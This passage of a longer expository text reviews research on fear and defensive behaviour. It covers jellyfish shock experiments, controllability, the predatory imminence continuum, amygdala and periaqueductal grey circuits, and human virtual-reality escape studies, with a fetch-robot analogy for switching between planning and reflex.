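Mahajan and colleagues looked for a variable weight in people by having 28 participants meet virtual jellyfish of four colours. On each of 240 trials, a participant either touched the jellyfish or withdrew their hand, and could then receive a painful electric shock. One colour was safer to touch and another safer to withdraw from, and the right choice avoided the shock 80% of the time. The other two colours gave shocks half the time whatever the participant did, until they became controllable in the second half of the experiment. Participants received 89 shocks on average, compared with the 120 expected from random choices.

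The direct measures of behaviour showed no significant effect.

| Prediction | p-value |
|---|---|
| People withdraw too often while two colours are uncontrollable | 0.0504 |
| This bias shrinks as control increases | 0.76 |
| People withdraw faster than they approach while two colours are uncontrollable | 0.088 |
| This difference in speed shrinks as control increases | 0.15 |

The researchers blame noisy measures, which cannot distinguish a Pavlovian error from a random try at the other action. That is plausible, but only the second prediction distinguishes a variable weight from a fixed one, and its result was far from significant.

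Model comparison instead supports the variable weight. The scores below estimate how well each model predicts data left out of the fitting, and lower scores are better.

| Model | Choices only | Choices and reaction times |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental learning | 8,202 | 12,539 |
| With a constant tendency to approach | 7,960 | 12,303 |
| With that tendency and a fixed Pavlovian weight | 7,948 | 12,296 |
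| With that tendency and a variable Pavlovian weight | 7,864 | 12,206 |

Adding a fixed weight improved the score for choices by only 12 points, while letting the weight vary improved it by 84. The largest gain came from a general tendency to touch the jellyfish, which has nothing to do with fear.

The fitted weight fell over the session, but people may also have reacted less to the shocks as they got used to them. Because control only increased, the design cannot separate these explanations. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter test would also include jellyfish that become less certain over time.

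### Controllability or predictability?

Both the decoy and the jellyfish experiments made outcomes less controllable by making them more random. A result that follows an action 80% of the time is easier to predict than one that occurs half the time whatever the person does. People might therefore have relied more on Pavlovian responses either because they lacked control or because they could not predict the outcome.

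Ligneul, Mainen and colleagues (2022), in *Stress-sensitive inference of task controllability*, separate the two with a quantity called transfer entropy:

control = H(S′ | S) − H(S′ | S, A)

H measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. The first term is the uncertainty about the next state S′ given only the current state S, and the second is the uncertainty given both S and the agent's action A. For example, the fetch robot might meet three automatic doors and press the button beside each one on half of its visits, at random.

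| Door | Uncertainty without knowing the action | Uncertainty knowing the action | Control | Surprise after learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens only if the robot presses the button | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | Low |
| Open on every second visit, whatever the robot does | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | Low |
| Open at random on half of visits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | High |

An arbiter based on controllability gives the Pavlovian response more weight at the second and third doors. One based on associability does so only at the third, because the robot can predict the second door perfectly even though it cannot influence it.

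Ligneul and colleagues asked people to work out how three shapes followed one another. Sometimes the next shape depended on the person's action and sometimes only on the previous shape, but the sequences were equally random in both cases. Participants occasionally predicted which shape would follow each of two actions, and different predictions implied that they thought their choice mattered. A model that compared predictions that included the action with predictions that ignored it explained participants' answers better than one that inferred control from uncertainty alone.

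In a further experiment, 27 people could learn to avoid electric shocks, and another 27 received the same sequence of shocks with no way to prevent them. Afterwards, in the shapes task, the second group needed more evidence before treating their actions as having an effect. Raab and colleagues had found that people quickly lowered their Pavlovian weight when they gained control, but participants in that study had lost only tickets, so a painful lack of control may be harder to unlearn.

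These results show that people can track control separately from uncertainty. This makes Dorfman and Gershman's theory more plausible, because the theory also compares predictions made with and without the action. The results do not show that control sets the Pavlovian weight, because the shapes task had no rewards or punishments and so no Pavlovian response to measure.

Mahajan and colleagues concede that associability cannot distinguish between kinds of uncertainty, but they argue that it extends easily to tasks with many steps, and that Dorfman and Gershman's weight fluctuates noticeably even when the degree of control is constant. An experiment could decide between the two accounts by using a shock that always follows one colour, whatever the person does. If controllability sets the weight, the colour should continue to influence behaviour strongly, but if surprise sets it, that influence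 should weaken as the shock becomes familiar.

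## Predatory imminence and the circuits of graded defence

Controllability and surprise indicate how far an agent can trust what it has learned, but neither measures how close the danger is. A rat that knows when a cat visits may not be surprised, but it still has to hide. In 1988 the psychologists Fanselow and Lester proposed that an animal chooses its defence based on how close it thinks it is to being caught. Their scale, the predatory imminence continuum, runs from no threat to fatal contact with a predator.

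Their theory explained how a frightened animal picks one of its few innate defences, a question Bolles had left open. In *Negative valence systems*, Fanselow compares this process to a car's gearbox. Imminence corresponds to the car's speed, the current defence to the gear, and the vigour of that defence to the engine speed. As a car accelerates, its engine turns faster until the driver changes gear. Similarly, as danger nears, the animal's current defence grows more vigorous until a different one replaces it.

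### Three stages of defence

The continuum begins when the animal leaves a safe place such as its nest, and it has three stages. *Adaptation of Threat Responses Within the Negative Valence Framework* (Smith, Markowitz and colleagues, 2022) lists what starts each stage and what rats do in it. *The role of learning in threat imminence and defensive behaviors* (Fanselow, 2018) discusses how much flexible action each stage allows.

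| Stage | What starts it | What a rat does | Room for learned action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-encounter | The rat enters a place where a predator might be | Stretches forward cautiously and eats fewer but larger meals | A good deal |
| Post-encounter | The rat detects a predator or a signal of one | Freezes, often against a wall or object | Very little |
| Circa-strike | The predator touches the rat or is about to | Jumps, screams, bites and runs erratically | Almost none |

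To study the pre-encounter stage, researchers kept rats for long periods in an enclosure with a safe nest and a separate feeding area, where they pressed a lever for food and the floor gave shocks at random. When shocks were rare, the rats made fewer trips but ate more on each, which reduced their time at risk and maintained their weight. When shocks became frequent enough, the rats ate so little that they lost weight. Smith and colleagues note that this happened at about the shock frequency that makes rats freeze. The type of danger stayed the same, so the change in its probability must have moved the rats from one stage to the next.

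A rat that detects a cat freezes because predators notice movement and often attack in response. Fanselow argues that the rat can no longer try out different actions, since one failure could kill it. The frozen rat also prepares for the next stage by becoming easier to startle with a sudden noise and less sensitive to pain.

Once the cat makes contact, staying still no longer protects the rat, and it bursts into movement. Its erratic path makes it harder to catch. Fanselow speculates that one function of panic is to help randomise the path by suppressing deliberate action.

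Learning still matters in the later stages because it can determine which fixed defence the animal uses. A rat that gets a shock as soon as it enters a new box doesn't freeze afterwards, but it does freeze if it had time to explore the box first. Fanselow concludes that the rat freezes because it has learned, in a single trial, to connect the box with the shock. Rats also fail to freeze when experimenters put them into a chamber at the same moment as a cat.

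Fanselow goes further and argues that animals learn to recognise most dangers, including natural predators. He cites as evidence rats that defended themselves the first time a motorised Lego "robogator" surged at them, although evolution can't have prepared them for it. The looming response is harder to explain this way, because it can start too soon after the shadow appears for the animal to learn what the shadow means.

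### Why metres are not enough

Behavioural ecologists call the distance at which prey starts to run its flight initiation distance. It varies a great deal even within one species. In field observations that Fanselow cites, Thomson's gazelles ran from a cheetah at a greater distance than from a lion, which is larger but slower, and they let a hyena come closer than either. They also let a car come closer when it was going to pass to one side than when it was driving straight at them.

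A faster predator leaves its prey less time to escape from the same distance. If a gazelle needs a four-second lead, it must run when a lion approaching at 14 metres per second is 56 metres away, or when a cheetah approaching at 25 metres per second is 100 metres away. *Tonic immobility and phenomenal consciousness in animals* notes that Fanselow and Lester's definition of imminence includes both physical distance and this expected time of arrival.

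The car would arrive just as soon on either course but is less likely to hit the gazelle on one of them, so imminence depends on more than time. It is the animal's own judgement of how close it is to capture, which combines distance, time and probability and can be wrong.

This makes the theory easy to misuse. Anyone could explain a rat's freezing by saying that imminence was moderate, and then cite the freezing as proof that it was. To test the theory fairly, researchers have to change the distance, timing or probability of the danger separately and predict what the animal will do, as they did in the experiments with rare and frequent shocks.

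### How long it pays to wait

A gazelle that ran from every distant lion would hardly eat. Flight initiation distance can therefore be understood as a trade-off, in which the animal should keep feeding as long as

value of the extra food > added chance of capture × cost of capture

Suppose a rat feeding in the open sees a cat ten metres away, walking towards it. The cat takes three seconds to cover two metres, and the rat eats one unit of food per second. The rat's death counts as a loss of 1,000 units. If the rat runs immediately, its chance of being caught is 0.1%, and this chance doubles with every two metres it lets the cat approach.

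| Cat's distance when the rat runs | Food gained by waiting | Chance of capture | Expected loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0 | 0.1% | 1 | −1 |
| 8 m | 3 | 0.2% | 2 | 1 |
| 6 m | 6 | 0.4% | 4 | 2 |
| 4 m | 9 | 0.8% | 8 | 1 |
| 2 m | 12 | 1.6% | 16 | −4 |

The rat does best if it runs when the cat is six metres away. Waiting until the cat is at four metres would gain three more units of food but add four units of expected loss. If the rat were so hungry that food was worth twice as much, it should wait until four metres. If the cat were three times as fast, the rat would gain only one unit of food for every two metres the cat approached, so it should run at eight metres or sooner. A midbrain escape threshold that shifts with hunger and the predator's speed could produce the same choices without the rat calculating any of this.

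Animals can also lower their risk before they meet a predator. Mobbs, Hagan and colleagues (2015), in *The ecology of human fear*, describe an equation by Lima and Dill for the chance of being killed over a period:

P(killed) = 1 − e^(−αdT)

Here α is the rate of encounters with predators, d is the chance of dying in an encounter, and T is the time spent at risk. Suppose a rat spends four hours a day in its feeding area, meets a predator once every ten hours there, and dies in 5% of encounters. Over 30 days, αdT is 0.1 × 0.05 × 120 = 0.6, and the chance of death is 45%. If larger meals halve the rat's time at risk, the chance falls to 26%. Changing its meals reduces T, whereas freezing and fleeing reduce d.

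### From the forebrain to the midbrain

Fanselow gives two forebrain regions, the medial prefrontal cortex and the ventral hippocampus, an important role in the pre-encounter stage. The hippocampus supplies information about the animal's surroundings. Perusini and Fanselow explain in *Neurobehavioral perspectives on the distinction between fear and anxiety* that the prefrontal cortex can increase or decrease fear. One part of it, the prelimbic cortex, connects to the basolateral amygdala and may strengthen fear. Another part, the infralimbic cortex, acts through inhibitory cells inside the amygdala to help suppress fear of something that is no longer dangerous. Perusini and Fanselow report this infralimbic connection in rats but not in mice.

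The basolateral amygdala combines signals about a cue or place with signals about harm, so it can learn that a tone predicts a shock. It sends its output to the central amygdala, both directly and through inhibitory cells. Within the central amygdala, the lateral part inhibits the medial part, which sends signals to the periaqueductal grey.

This last link also works through inhibition. Tovote, Esposito and colleagues (2016), in *Midbrain circuits for defensive behaviour*, traced a pathway from the central amygdala to the ventrolateral periaqueductal grey, the lower outer part of that region. Inhibitory signals from the amygdala suppress local inhibitory cells there, which frees output cells to make the animal freeze through their connections to the medulla, at the base of the brain. The basal ganglia release movements in a similar way.

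The central amygdala also contains two groups of cells that inhibit each other, one promoting freezing and the other flight, according to Reis (2023). Suppose, as a made-up example, that each group's activity equals its own input minus 1.2 times the other group's activity, and can't fall below zero. If the freezing cells receive an input of 10, the flight cells stay silent until their own input exceeds 12. Once the flight cells start to fire, they weaken the freezing cells, which then inhibit them less, and flight soon takes over completely. The flight cells' input must then drop below 8.3 before the freezing cells recover. The animal therefore switches sharply and doesn't dither when the two inputs are nearly equal. With weaker inhibition, both groups could be active together.

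Signs of a predator reach the midbrain mainly by a different route, through other parts of the amygdala and then three linked groups of cells in the medial hypothalamus, which connect to the dorsal (upper) periaqueductal grey. A neighbouring hypothalamic circuit handles aggressive members of the animal's own species. Silva and colleagues report that silencing this second circuit weakens defence against an aggressive rival, while silencing the predator circuit does not. The brain thus has no single danger signal that every defence depends on.

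The direct route from the superior colliculus to the periaqueductal grey is faster and bypasses the hypothalamus. The colliculus also reaches the amygdala through the thalamus. Silva and colleagues suggest that the direct route may produce escape and the amygdala route may produce freezing, which would explain why the same shadow can cause either response.

### What stimulation and lesions show

Researchers have tested these circuits by stimulating some parts and destroying or silencing others. The results below come from Silva and colleagues and from *Freeze for action*, a review of research on freezing.

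| Region | Effect of stimulation | Effect of damage or silencing |
|---|---|---|
| Central amygdala | Freezing and a slower heartbeat | Blocks learned fear reactions |
| Ventromedial hypothalamus | Freezing when weak, bursts of activity when strong | Weakens defence against predators |
| Superior colliculus | Defensive behaviour | Weakens reactions to sudden movement overhead |
| Ventrolateral periaqueductal grey | Freezing | Disrupts freezing |
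| Dorsal periaqueductal grey | Sudden running and jumping | Leaves freezing largely intact |

The hypothalamic result fits the gearbox comparison well, because turning up one signal changes the type of defence as well as its strength. This evidence is not conclusive, since stronger stimulation may activate additional cells with a different function.

The periaqueductal grey appears to be the last step that all these defences share. In early experiments, damaging it abolished the fear responses produced by stimulating the amygdala or hypothalamus, but damaging either of those regions did not abolish the responses produced by stimulating the periaqueductal grey. *Brain sites involved in endogenous analgesia*, a 2026 review, adds that animals can carry out complete defensive acts without input from above the brainstem. The higher regions therefore influence when these acts occur, but the movements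 don't depend on them.

*PAG-dependent defensive strategy selection* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the dorsal and ventrolateral parts of the PAG compete. The researchers paired a shock with a 60-decibel tone for some mice and an 80-decibel tone for others. After a few pairings, mice mostly froze at the quiet tone but jumped and darted at the loud one. Silencing the dorsal part in mice trained with the loud tone made them freeze more and move less. Silencing the ventrolateral part in mice trained with the quiet tone made them freeze less and dart more.

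Silencing neither part fully replaced one defence with another. During the final two loud tones, silencing the dorsal part did not significantly reduce jumping (p = 0.051) or darting (p = 0.276). Silencing the ventrolateral part never caused jumping, and it made mice more active even before the first shock, so some of the effect may have been general restlessness. Jumping also did not increase steadily with danger, since fewer mice jumped at the loud tone with the strongest shock than with a medium one.

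Fanselow Lab's *Predatory Imminence Continuum* attributes rapid switching between stages to inhibition between the structures for freezing and for active escape. Qiu and colleagues' results fit this account but don't show that the two parts inhibit each other directly. The researchers tested only male mice and silenced each part as a whole rather than targeting specific cell types.

### Measuring all three stages in the same mice

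Most experiments measure one stage at a time, so they can't show whether a bad experience shifts an animal's defences as a whole. In *Anxiety, fear, panic*, Hoffman, Trott and colleagues (2022) developed a five-day procedure to test this and used it on 16 mice, eight of each sex. On the first day, half of the mice received ten unpredictable shocks over an hour, and the other half spent the same time in the box without shocks.

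| Day | Stage | Test | Result in shocked mice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Pre-encounter | Twelve minutes in an open arena, with a bright light at one end for the middle four | Moved more slowly in the second minute but did not avoid the light more |
| 3 and 4 | Post-encounter | One shock in a new box, then eight minutes in that box the next day | Froze more on day 4 |
| 5 | Circa-strike | Sixteen ten-second bursts of white noise in the first day's box | Froze between noises and burst into movement when they began |

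The evidence is strongest for freezing, where the groups clearly differed (p = 0.003). The pre-encounter result is weak because it is based on one minute of slower movement (p = 0.05).

The noise test requires more care because its score depends on how active the mouse was beforehand. Hoffman and colleagues measured each burst by dividing the mouse's peak activity during the noise by the sum of its peaks before and during the noise. A frozen mouse that goes from a peak of 10 to a peak of 90 scores 0.9. A mouse that was already exploring at 90 and continues at 90 scores 0.5, although both moved equally fast during the noise. The shocked mice froze more beforehand, so this measure would make their bursts look larger even if they weren't.

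The researchers acknowledge the problem and also report speed, which does not depend on the earlier baseline. The shocked mice reached about 15 centimetres per second at the start of the first four noises and were faster than the others during the first two seconds. They did not dart more often, so the shocks seem to have increased only the size of the bursts. Both groups heard the same noise, which suggests its effect depended on the stage a mouse was already in. However, the shocked mice were back in the box where they had received ten shocks, so the test cannot separate a lasting effect of stress from fear of that box.

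Stress doesn't always lead to more active defence. Qiu and colleagues exposed mice to a different stressor and trained them with the loud tone 15 days later. These mice froze more and jumped less than unstressed mice, and fewer cells in their dorsal periaqueductal grey were active. The stressor, the delay and the test all differed from those of Hoffman and colleagues, so it isn't clear which difference reversed the result.

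### Graded defence compared with an on-off switch

The office fetch robot has an on-off arbiter, which gives the policy full control until contact is half a second away and then switches to the reflex. In a rat, control shifts from slower, planned defence to faster, fixed defence in several steps, and the strength of the response also varies within each step. This handoff starts well before the predator attacks.

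In *A corticostriatal circuit mediates the switching of defensive responses*, Ge, Ren and colleagues (2026) played mice two ten-second tones in a row, with a shock at the end of the second. After training, the mice froze more during the first tone and ran and jumped more during the second. They still fled more during the second tone when the researchers swapped the two sounds, so closeness in time to the shock seems to have mattered more than pitch. In recordings from 34 mice, bursts of speed came sooner after each signal and grew larger as the shock approached.

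As danger grows, more layers take part in defence, at least at first. When a rat detects a predator, its amygdala and periaqueductal grey become more involved, while its forebrain continues to supply information about the place and the threat. But in the final, circa-strike stage, as Perusini and Fanselow describe it, the midbrain dominates and forebrain circuits are inhibited, so fewer layers control the rat's behaviour.

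Ge and colleagues used light to activate cells in the striatum, part of the basal ganglia, that receive input from the prefrontal cortex. Activating one type of these cells made mice respond sooner to the more threatening tone. A pathway from the prefrontal cortex can therefore speed up an urgent defence, although artificial stimulation doesn't prove that the pathway normally does so. The forebrain may help to start the handoff even if it has little influence on the movements that follow.

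A designer could give the fetch robot a similar sequence. Three seconds before contact, the robot would slow down, but its policy would still determine the route. At one second it would stop, and at half a second or on contact it would reverse. Alfred's safety rule already worked in similar steps. A false alarm at the first step only slows the robot a little, so the designer can make that trigger sensitive without stopping the robot every few minutes.

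Such a robot would need more thresholds than one with a single switch, and the designer would have to prevent it from alternating between responses at each one. Its stages would also all fail together if they relied on the same faulty estimate of time to contact. The brain reduces this risk by using partly separate routes for smells, looming shadows and learned cues. The robot could do the same if its camera triggered slowing, its range sensor triggered stopping and its bumper triggered reversing.

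## Does control pass from planning to reflex in people?

As a predator closes in on a rat, control shifts towards faster and more fixed defences. This is harder to test in people because researchers cannot expose volunteers to real predators. They have instead used computer games with electric shocks and, more recently, virtual reality.

Several kinds of control system could produce the results seen in people. A switch would leave planning in full control until danger crossed a threshold, then give full control to a fixed defence. A blend would let both act all the time and give the fixed defence more weight as danger neared. A fast planner would stay in control throughout but have less time to choose.

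### A chase through a maze

In 2007, Dean Mobbs and colleagues at University College London scanned people's brains while they tried to escape a virtual predator in a two-dimensional maze. The predator could chase them, catch them and cause a painful shock. According to the review *Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward*, while people stayed out of reach, they reported little distress, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and basolateral amygdala were active. When the predator came close, prefrontal activity fell, and the central amygdala and periaqueductal grey became active.

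The scans don't show that people switch abruptly from planning to instinct, although an article in Discover described them as "flicking from one to the other". If the switch happened three steps from the predator in some chases and seven steps away in others, the average over many chases would change gradually, just as it would with a blend of the two.

In a follow-up study, people made more steering errors when a shock was imminent, and the predator caught them as a result. They also reported the most panic then, and their panic rose with activity in the periaqueductal grey. The errors might mean that a crude fixed defence had taken over, but a planner with too little time would also make more mistakes.

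### Fast and slow attackers

In *How cognitive and reactive fear circuits optimize escape decisions in humans*, Qi, Hassabis and colleagues (2018) studied the decision to flee. Twenty-eight people lay in a scanner and watched a virtual predator move along a runway towards a triangle representing them. They earned more money the longer they waited, but had to press a button to flee before the predator attacked. If it caught them, they lost the money from that trial and got a mild shock.

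The predator's colour indicated how early it was likely to attack. "Fast" attackers charged from about 50 units away on average and "slow" attackers from about 25, though both moved at the same speeds. They approached at four units per second before charging, so a fast attacker would typically charge after about 7 seconds and a slow one after about 13.

The periaqueductal grey and the midcingulate cortex, a region involved in controlling movement, were more active in the two seconds before people fled from fast attackers than in a control condition without money or shocks. The hippocampus, posterior cingulate cortex and ventromedial prefrontal cortex were more active before people fled from slow attackers. Qi and colleagues call these the "reactive" and "cognitive" fear circuits.

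However, nobody could escape by reacting to the charge, because the researchers had set the speeds so that fleeing after it began was too late. People had to learn when each colour tended to attack and choose a moment to flee before then. The attack distances had a standard deviation of 20 units, so to keep the risk of capture at about 16%, a person had to flee when a slow attacker was 45 units away or a fast one was 70 units away. Both choices require predicting the attack, so neither is a reflex in the usual sense.

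People also fled from fast attackers at greater distances. The periaqueductal grey was therefore more active before flight from the more distant predator, which fits the idea that people judge imminence by time rather than by distance alone.

One result suggests that people chose less flexibly when they had less time. They fled earlier from slow attackers when they risked two shocks instead of one (p = 0.013), but not from fast ones. However, fast attackers also left them less room to flee earlier. The attacker started about 79 units away, so a person who already fled at 70 units could have fled only about two seconds sooner.

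Fung and Qi (2019), in *Slow escape decisions are swayed by trait anxiety*, reanalysed these data using participants' scores on an anxiety questionnaire. People with higher scores fled earlier from slow attackers but not from fast ones. A score 20 points higher corresponded to fleeing about 11 units, or nearly three seconds, earlier. Anxious people escaped slow attackers more often but earned less money overall. They also had more activity in the hippocampus, medial prefrontal cortex, amygdala and insula when they faced slow attackers.

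This result fits the idea that anxiety works mainly through planning and so should lose its influence once a reflex takes over. People had less room to adjust their choices with fast attackers, which could again be a problem, although the effect remained when the researchers corrected for the smaller spread of choices. The statistics also overstate the strength of the evidence, because they count about 1,600 trials although anxiety varied only among 28 people.

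Anxiety can also affect responses to a danger that is only seconds away. Abend, Ruiz and colleagues (2022), in *Threat imminence reveals links among unfolding of anticipatory physiological response*, studied 25 young people with anxiety disorders and 25 without. A shape on a screen signalled that unavoidable, painful heat would follow in eight seconds. As the pain came closer, sweating increased more in the anxious group. This makes it doubtful that anxiety stops mattering whenever a threat is near, though it doesn't directly contradict Fung and Qi, who measured a decision in healthy adults.

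### What a brain scan can show about control

A brain region can be active during an escape without controlling it. A meter on the fetch robot's brake wire would register a current whether the bumper or the route planner had applied the brake. Similarly, the periaqueductal grey lies near the end of the path to many defensive movements, so a planned escape could activate it too. People in the scanner only pressed a button, which is not an innate form of flight, so the activity might also reflect a faster heartbeat or the expectation of pain.

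The scans are also too slow to establish which brain region acted first in a quick escape. Qi and colleagues took one image every two seconds, and the blood signal in each image lags behind nerve cell activity by several seconds. Such scans can still show that two conditions differ on average.

Other scans do not show activity simply moving from the cortex to the midbrain. In *Endogenous opioid system modulates proximal and distal threat signals*, activity increased in the brainstem, insula and cingulate cortex as a threat approached, and no region became more active as it moved away. In *Threat Detection in Nearby Space Mobilizes Human Ventral Premotor Cortex* (de Borst and de Gelder, 2022), figures approaching in a three-dimensional virtual scene produced stronger responses in two areas of the cortex that help guide movement in nearby space. Control could still pass to the midbrain, since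 a region can stay active after it loses control, but both results count against the idea that the cortex shuts down when danger is close.

Electrodes inside the brain can track much faster changes. Surgeons sometimes implant them in people with epilepsy to locate the source of seizures, and some of these patients agree to take part in experiments. In *Cortical-limbic circuit dynamics of approach-avoidance conflict in humans* (2026), 20 patients played a game like Pac-Man in which they collected rewards and risked attack by a ghost. Slow theta rhythms in the hippocampus, amygdala and parts of the frontal cortex strengthened as patients approached the rewards and weakened when they retreated. When an attack was imminent, fast activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobe, rose and stayed high. If control simply passed from the prefrontal cortex to the midbrain,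 this activity should have fallen, although the 2007 chase experiment implicated a different part of the prefrontal cortex.

A University of Macau statement (2025) describes another set of recordings from inside the brain, made while people fled from fast and slow attackers. It reports that the "cognitive" circuit tracked the level of threat while people took in information, and the "reactive" circuit was mainly active during the escape itself. This is good evidence for an order of events within a single escape, but it doesn't show that one system took control from the other, because a planner would also have to assess the threat before starting a movement.

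In a related study, *The human hypothalamus coordinates switching between different survival actions*, people used a joystick either to hunt a virtual prey or to escape a virtual predator. They moved at the same speed in both tasks, and failure carried the same 14% chance of a shock, so movement or expected pain is less likely to explain a difference between the tasks. But switching actions does not necessarily mean switching controllers, since a planner can change from hunting to fleeing by itself.

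The strongest evidence for a real switch comes from cells. According to the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, the hair-trigger escape cells in the mouse midbrain are roughly either on or off. Still, a planner could help determine when these cells receive enough input to fire. Electrical stimulation of the same region in people has caused symptoms of panic. This shows that the region can produce an alarm state, but it doesn't show when the region does so in ordinary life.

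### Fleeing a panther in virtual reality

People in a scanner can't run, and a button or joystick limits what they can do. Dominik Bach's group, based in London and Bonn, therefore gave people virtual-reality headsets and let them move around a real five-by-ten-metre space. *Functional sophistication in human escape* (Sporrer, Brookes and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments, with 29 and 30 people. Participants picked fruit from a virtual bush, with a shelter five metres behind it. Threats such as a bear, a dog, a spider or a rolling rock came out of the grass, and on half of these trials they turned aside before reaching the person. If a threat made contact, the display turned red, an unpleasant noise played and the person lost the fruit from that trial.

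People adjusted their escape to the threat. They began fleeing after about 1.2 to 1.3 seconds when they had 1.5 seconds to get away, and after 2.5 to 2.9 seconds when they had 5 seconds. They entered the shelter on about 40% of trials with the rock, which couldn't chase them, and on 65 to 76% of trials with other threats.

People also stopped fleeing if the danger passed. When a fast animal attacked, people who had started to flee failed to reach the shelter 14% of the time in the first experiment and 23% in the second. When the animal turned aside, they failed to reach it 64% and 37% of the time. At least a quarter of these interrupted escapes had begun before the animal turned. These results rule out a defence that must continue to the end once it starts, but not a reflex that lasts only as long as something is approaching.

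For a stricter test, Sporrer and colleagues changed the rules in the second experiment and introduced a panther that was new to participants. In one part, they gave people an invisible force shield that made the shelter unnecessary, a change psychologists call devaluation. A planner should stop running to the shelter at once, whereas a habit or an innate flight response should persist at first. In another part, a sign indicated that the panther might stop if the person raised both hands. In a third, turning the head towards the panther was deadly, and people had to discover this.

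| Change | Result without the change, or at first | Result with the change, or after practice |
|---|---|---|
| Force shield | 80% fled to the shelter | 3% fled |
| Raised hands might stop the panther | 87% fled to the shelter | None fled |
| Looking at the panther is deadly | 90% died on the first trial | 18.5% died on the seventh |

The first two rows describe the first attack people faced under each condition, so these people had no chance to unlearn fleeing through repetition. This is the best evidence that planning controls human escape at these time scales. The pigeons, in contrast, kept pecking at a key even though pecking lost them food.

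Some reactions were less flexible. Behind the shield, people still picked fruit more slowly when the panther appeared (0.8 pieces per second instead of 1.1) and moved their heads more. Sporrer and colleagues suggest that simpler mechanisms control these reactions. That may be right, but someone who is safe might also reasonably stop to look at a panther, especially if the shield is invisible.

The experiment also gave people time to plan before the danger appeared. They knew about the shield from the start of the trial, and the panther came out between 1 and 11 seconds after they began to pick fruit. A person could decide in advance to stay put and then do so without further thought. The results therefore show that knowledge of the outcome guided what people did, but not that they worked out a plan within 1.5 seconds.

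For fast animals, 1.5 seconds was the longest a person could wait and still reach the shelter at the same moment as the animal, so contact could be more than 1.5 seconds away. Sporrer and colleagues assumed that people ran at two metres per second. A person therefore needed 2.5 seconds to run the five metres to the shelter, and the animal needed four seconds to get there. An animal running at eight metres per second would have started 32 metres from the shelter and 27 metres from the person, and would have taken almost 3.4 seconds to reach someone who stood still. By comparison, the fetch robot's reflex acts half a second before contact. Sporrer and colleagues say that people may fall back on simpler methods when they have less time, and that nobody has yet repeated the tests with the changed rules.

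### Later studies of movement and freezing

*Human escape follows a structured movement pattern shaped by threat and context* (2025), a newer paper from Bach's group, examines the movements themselves, using virtual predators, other aggressive animals and hostile people. As its title states, human escape has a regular structure that also depends on the situation. A flexible decision could start a fairly standard movement, so similar-looking escapes are weak evidence that the decision was reflexive.

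*Human movements during unsuccessful threat encounters* (2025) examined 221 virtual encounters, spread across 23 participants, in which the threat caught the participant. The last act before capture was walking in about 43% of encounters, reaching in about 15% and running in only about 4%. If a fixed defence reliably took over at close range, more participants should have been running or dodging when they were caught. However, the analysis left out every encounter in which the participant escaped, and the researchers think that many people had lost track of the threat.

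Virtual threats may also be too harmless to set off a fixed defence. In *Investigation of human defence responses in a virtual reality environment*, Maithani and Asthana (2026) had 39 people face an attacker on an ordinary screen and press one key to fight or another to flee. Reaction times varied with the attacker's distance and whether there was a way out, but people mostly chose to fight in every condition. The researchers suggest this was because losing had no consequences.

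Stegmann and Gamer (2026), in *Electrocortical and Physiological Correlates of Memory and Attention*, used real electric shocks. Sixty people saw a cross whose colour indicated whether a shock was certain, would not come, or could be prevented by pressing a key quickly. They then looked at a face for six seconds and had to press as soon as its expression turned angry. The time limit adjusted to their speed so that they failed about half the time.

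When people could avoid the shock, their hearts slowed and their gaze stayed near the centre of the screen. A brain rhythm that weakens during close visual attention also dropped further. The slowed heart and still gaze resemble the freezing of a rat that has detected a cat. The certain shock was just as close in time and more likely to come, so imminence alone can't explain the difference. The state seems to prepare people to act, and in earlier experiments of this kind, people who showed it more strongly on a given trial responded faster.

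Stegmann and Gamer also mention an experiment by Löw and colleagues in which a threat came closer step by step. The startle reflex, a flinch at a sudden noise, grew stronger at first, then weakened just before people could act to avoid the threat. The brain was therefore suppressing at least one reflex at the moment of greatest danger, presumably to keep it from interfering with the planned response.

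### Reflexes, habits and plans

Dividing behaviour between a "reactive" and a "cognitive" system groups several different kinds together. In 2018, the neuroscientists Joseph LeDoux and Nathaniel Daw proposed six categories.

| Category | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reflex | A trigger moves a limited set of muscles | Flinching at a loud noise |
| Fixed reaction | An innate or learned trigger starts a larger innate response | Freezing |
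| Habit | A cue triggers a learned act, whatever the act now achieves | Avoiding something long after it has become harmless |
| Action learned from its outcome | The agent repeats an act because it has prevented harm | Crossing a box to avoid a shock |
| Unconscious planning | The agent works out what an act will lead to, without awareness | Finding a new route around a danger |
| Conscious planning | The agent does the same with awareness | Changing route after noticing suspicious strangers ahead |

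A learned habit can be as quick and automatic as a fixed reaction. A person who has practised a fire drill many times may head for the usual exit when the alarm sounds, even if that exit is now blocked. Speed and lack of thought therefore do not prove that evolution fixed a response.

In rats, freezing and learned avoidance depend on partly different circuits. A rat needs its central amygdala to freeze at a signal it has learned to associate with a shock, but not to perform a learned action that avoids the shock. The learned action requires the basal amygdala and its connection to the ventral striatum. Researchers who label all rapid defence in people "reactive" could miss this difference.

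By these criteria, running to the shelter in Sporrer and colleagues' experiment was neither a habit nor a fixed reaction, because it stopped as soon as the shelter lost its value. LeDoux and Daw still think it plausible that slow, elaborate planning is most useful while an agent is fairly safe, and that simpler processes take over as danger nears. Their scheme allows for more than one such handoff, and for a learned process to take control before an innate one does.

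### Telling a switch, a blend and a fast planner apart

An experiment could distinguish these arbiters by making flight a mistake and then shortening the time to respond. Suppose a person behind a force shield values staying 0.6 more than fleeing, while the panther produces an urge of 1 to flee. The table applies the earlier blending equation to this hypothetical case. As the time shortens, the Pavlovian weight ω jumps from 0 to 1 in the switch and rises from 0 to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 in the blend. In the fast planner, ω stays at 0, but choices become less accurate as μ falls from 5 to 3, 1 and 0.2.

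| Time to respond | Chance of fleeing with a switch | With a blend | With a fast planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1.5 seconds | 5% | 20% | 14% |
| 0.5 seconds | 99% | 55% | 35% |
| 0.2 seconds | 99% | 97% | 47% |

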